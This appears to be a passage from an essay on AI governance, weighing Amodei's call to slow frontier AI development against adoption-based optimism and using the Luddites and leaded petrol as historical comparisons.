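Amodei doubts there will be enough time unless people create it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He notes that four years earlier AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, whereas they now do most of the programming at the leading AI developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower improvement in AI's capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

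In his November essay, Amodei rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments do. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles he proposes for legislation, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the essay also disclosed a training delay.

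Amodei is relying on adaptation too, so he has more in common with Narayanan and Kapoor than their titles suggest. Let R be the time people need to respond to a danger, and H the time before it does serious harm. Adaptation comes in time only if:

R < H

Narayanan and Kapoor expect H to be long because organisations adopt technology slowly. Amodei wants to lengthen H by slowing development and shorten R by having people look for dangers before a model is in use.

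Slow adoption is a good reason to expect time to deal with job losses. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* reports that AI has sped up software companies but so far had little effect on total employment. Slow adoption offers little protection against cyberattacks or biological weapons, because an attacker does not have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganise. It also doesn't help much if AI speeds up AI research, since the companies that build the models can use them at once. If AI already writes most of those companies' code, adoption there took a few years rather than decades.

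Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, because even if the risk depends on people's choices, it could be too large for any realistic choice to remove.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf therefore questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Andreessen made a related point in 2023, when he compared AI executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. His firm invests in AI companies, so he has an interest in lighter rules. Amodei's and Andreessen's interests are good reasons to want independent evidence. Kehoe's ties to the lead industry did not prove him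 wrong about lead, but they made it important for someone else to check his claims, and Patterson and Needleman eventually did.

Extra time would also help only if people used it well. Americans wasted most of the decades before the first federal limits on leaded petrol, because hardly anyone outside the industry studied the danger. Slowing AI development would be much more valuable if governments or independent researchers spent the time testing the models.

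### Whether opposition to AI will fail

Some writers separately claim that opponents of AI will lose politically. Transformer supports this claim with the history of the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking a capital offence. The textile industry employed as many as a million people, but there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites. Most people had no skilled textile job to lose and could expect cheaper cloth.

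The Luddites lost, but they were right that the machines would hurt them. New jobs were slow to arrive, and for about three decades before the 1840s, productivity and profits rose while wages and living standards did not. Transformer accepts that the disruption from AI could be even worse, and that new jobs might never make up for the ones lost. It also notes that AI threatens lawyers, doctors and other professionals, who have much more political influence than the Luddites had. Even so, it expects their opposition to fail, mainly because most people would benefit from cheaper services.

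That forecast may be correct, but it could weaken the case for optimism. If AI will turn out well only because people adapt, and adapting requires some laws that powerful companies dislike, then critics need to win some of the time.

An optimist can avoid this contradiction by distinguishing attempts to stop a technology from attempts to change it. Americans never removed cars from their streets, and Cincinnati's voters refused even to slow them down. But after the second alarm, Congress required safety standards for every new car, and people kept driving.
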